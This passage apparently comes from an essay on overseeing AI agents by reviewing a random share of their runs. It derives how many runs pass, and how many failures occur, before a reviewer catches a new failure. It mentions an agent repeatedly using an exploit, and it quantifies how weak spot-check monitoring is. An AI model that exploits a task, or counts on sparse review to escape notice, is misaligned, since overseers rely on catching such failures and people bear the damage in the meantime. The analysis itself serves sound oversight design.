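People don't have to choose between watching everything and watching nothing. An overseer can review a random share of runs, much as the mentor in the theory answers some questions at random, and return to full supervision if something goes wrong. The $3/n$ rule also shows how quickly such reviews find a new failure. Suppose the failure appears in a share $f$ of runs, the overseer reviews a share $a$, and recognises the failure with probability $q$. They have a 95% chance of having caught it at least once after about

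$$\frac{3}{a\, f\, q}$$

runs. If the overseer reviews 5% of runs and never overlooks a failure, an exploit that the agent uses every time comes to light within about 60 runs. One that appears in 1% of runs takes about 6,000.

Multiplying by $f$ gives the number of failures in the meantime, $3/(aq)$, which is 60 in both cases. Rare failures take longer to find but do the same total damage before then. If the reviewer is as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment ($q = 0.136$), the number rises to about 440.

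How far an overseer can withdraw depends on how many failures people can tolerate before someone notices. Sixty wrongly deleted files may be acceptable if there is a backup, but even one collision with a cyclist is too many, and reviewing the run afterward cannot prevent it.
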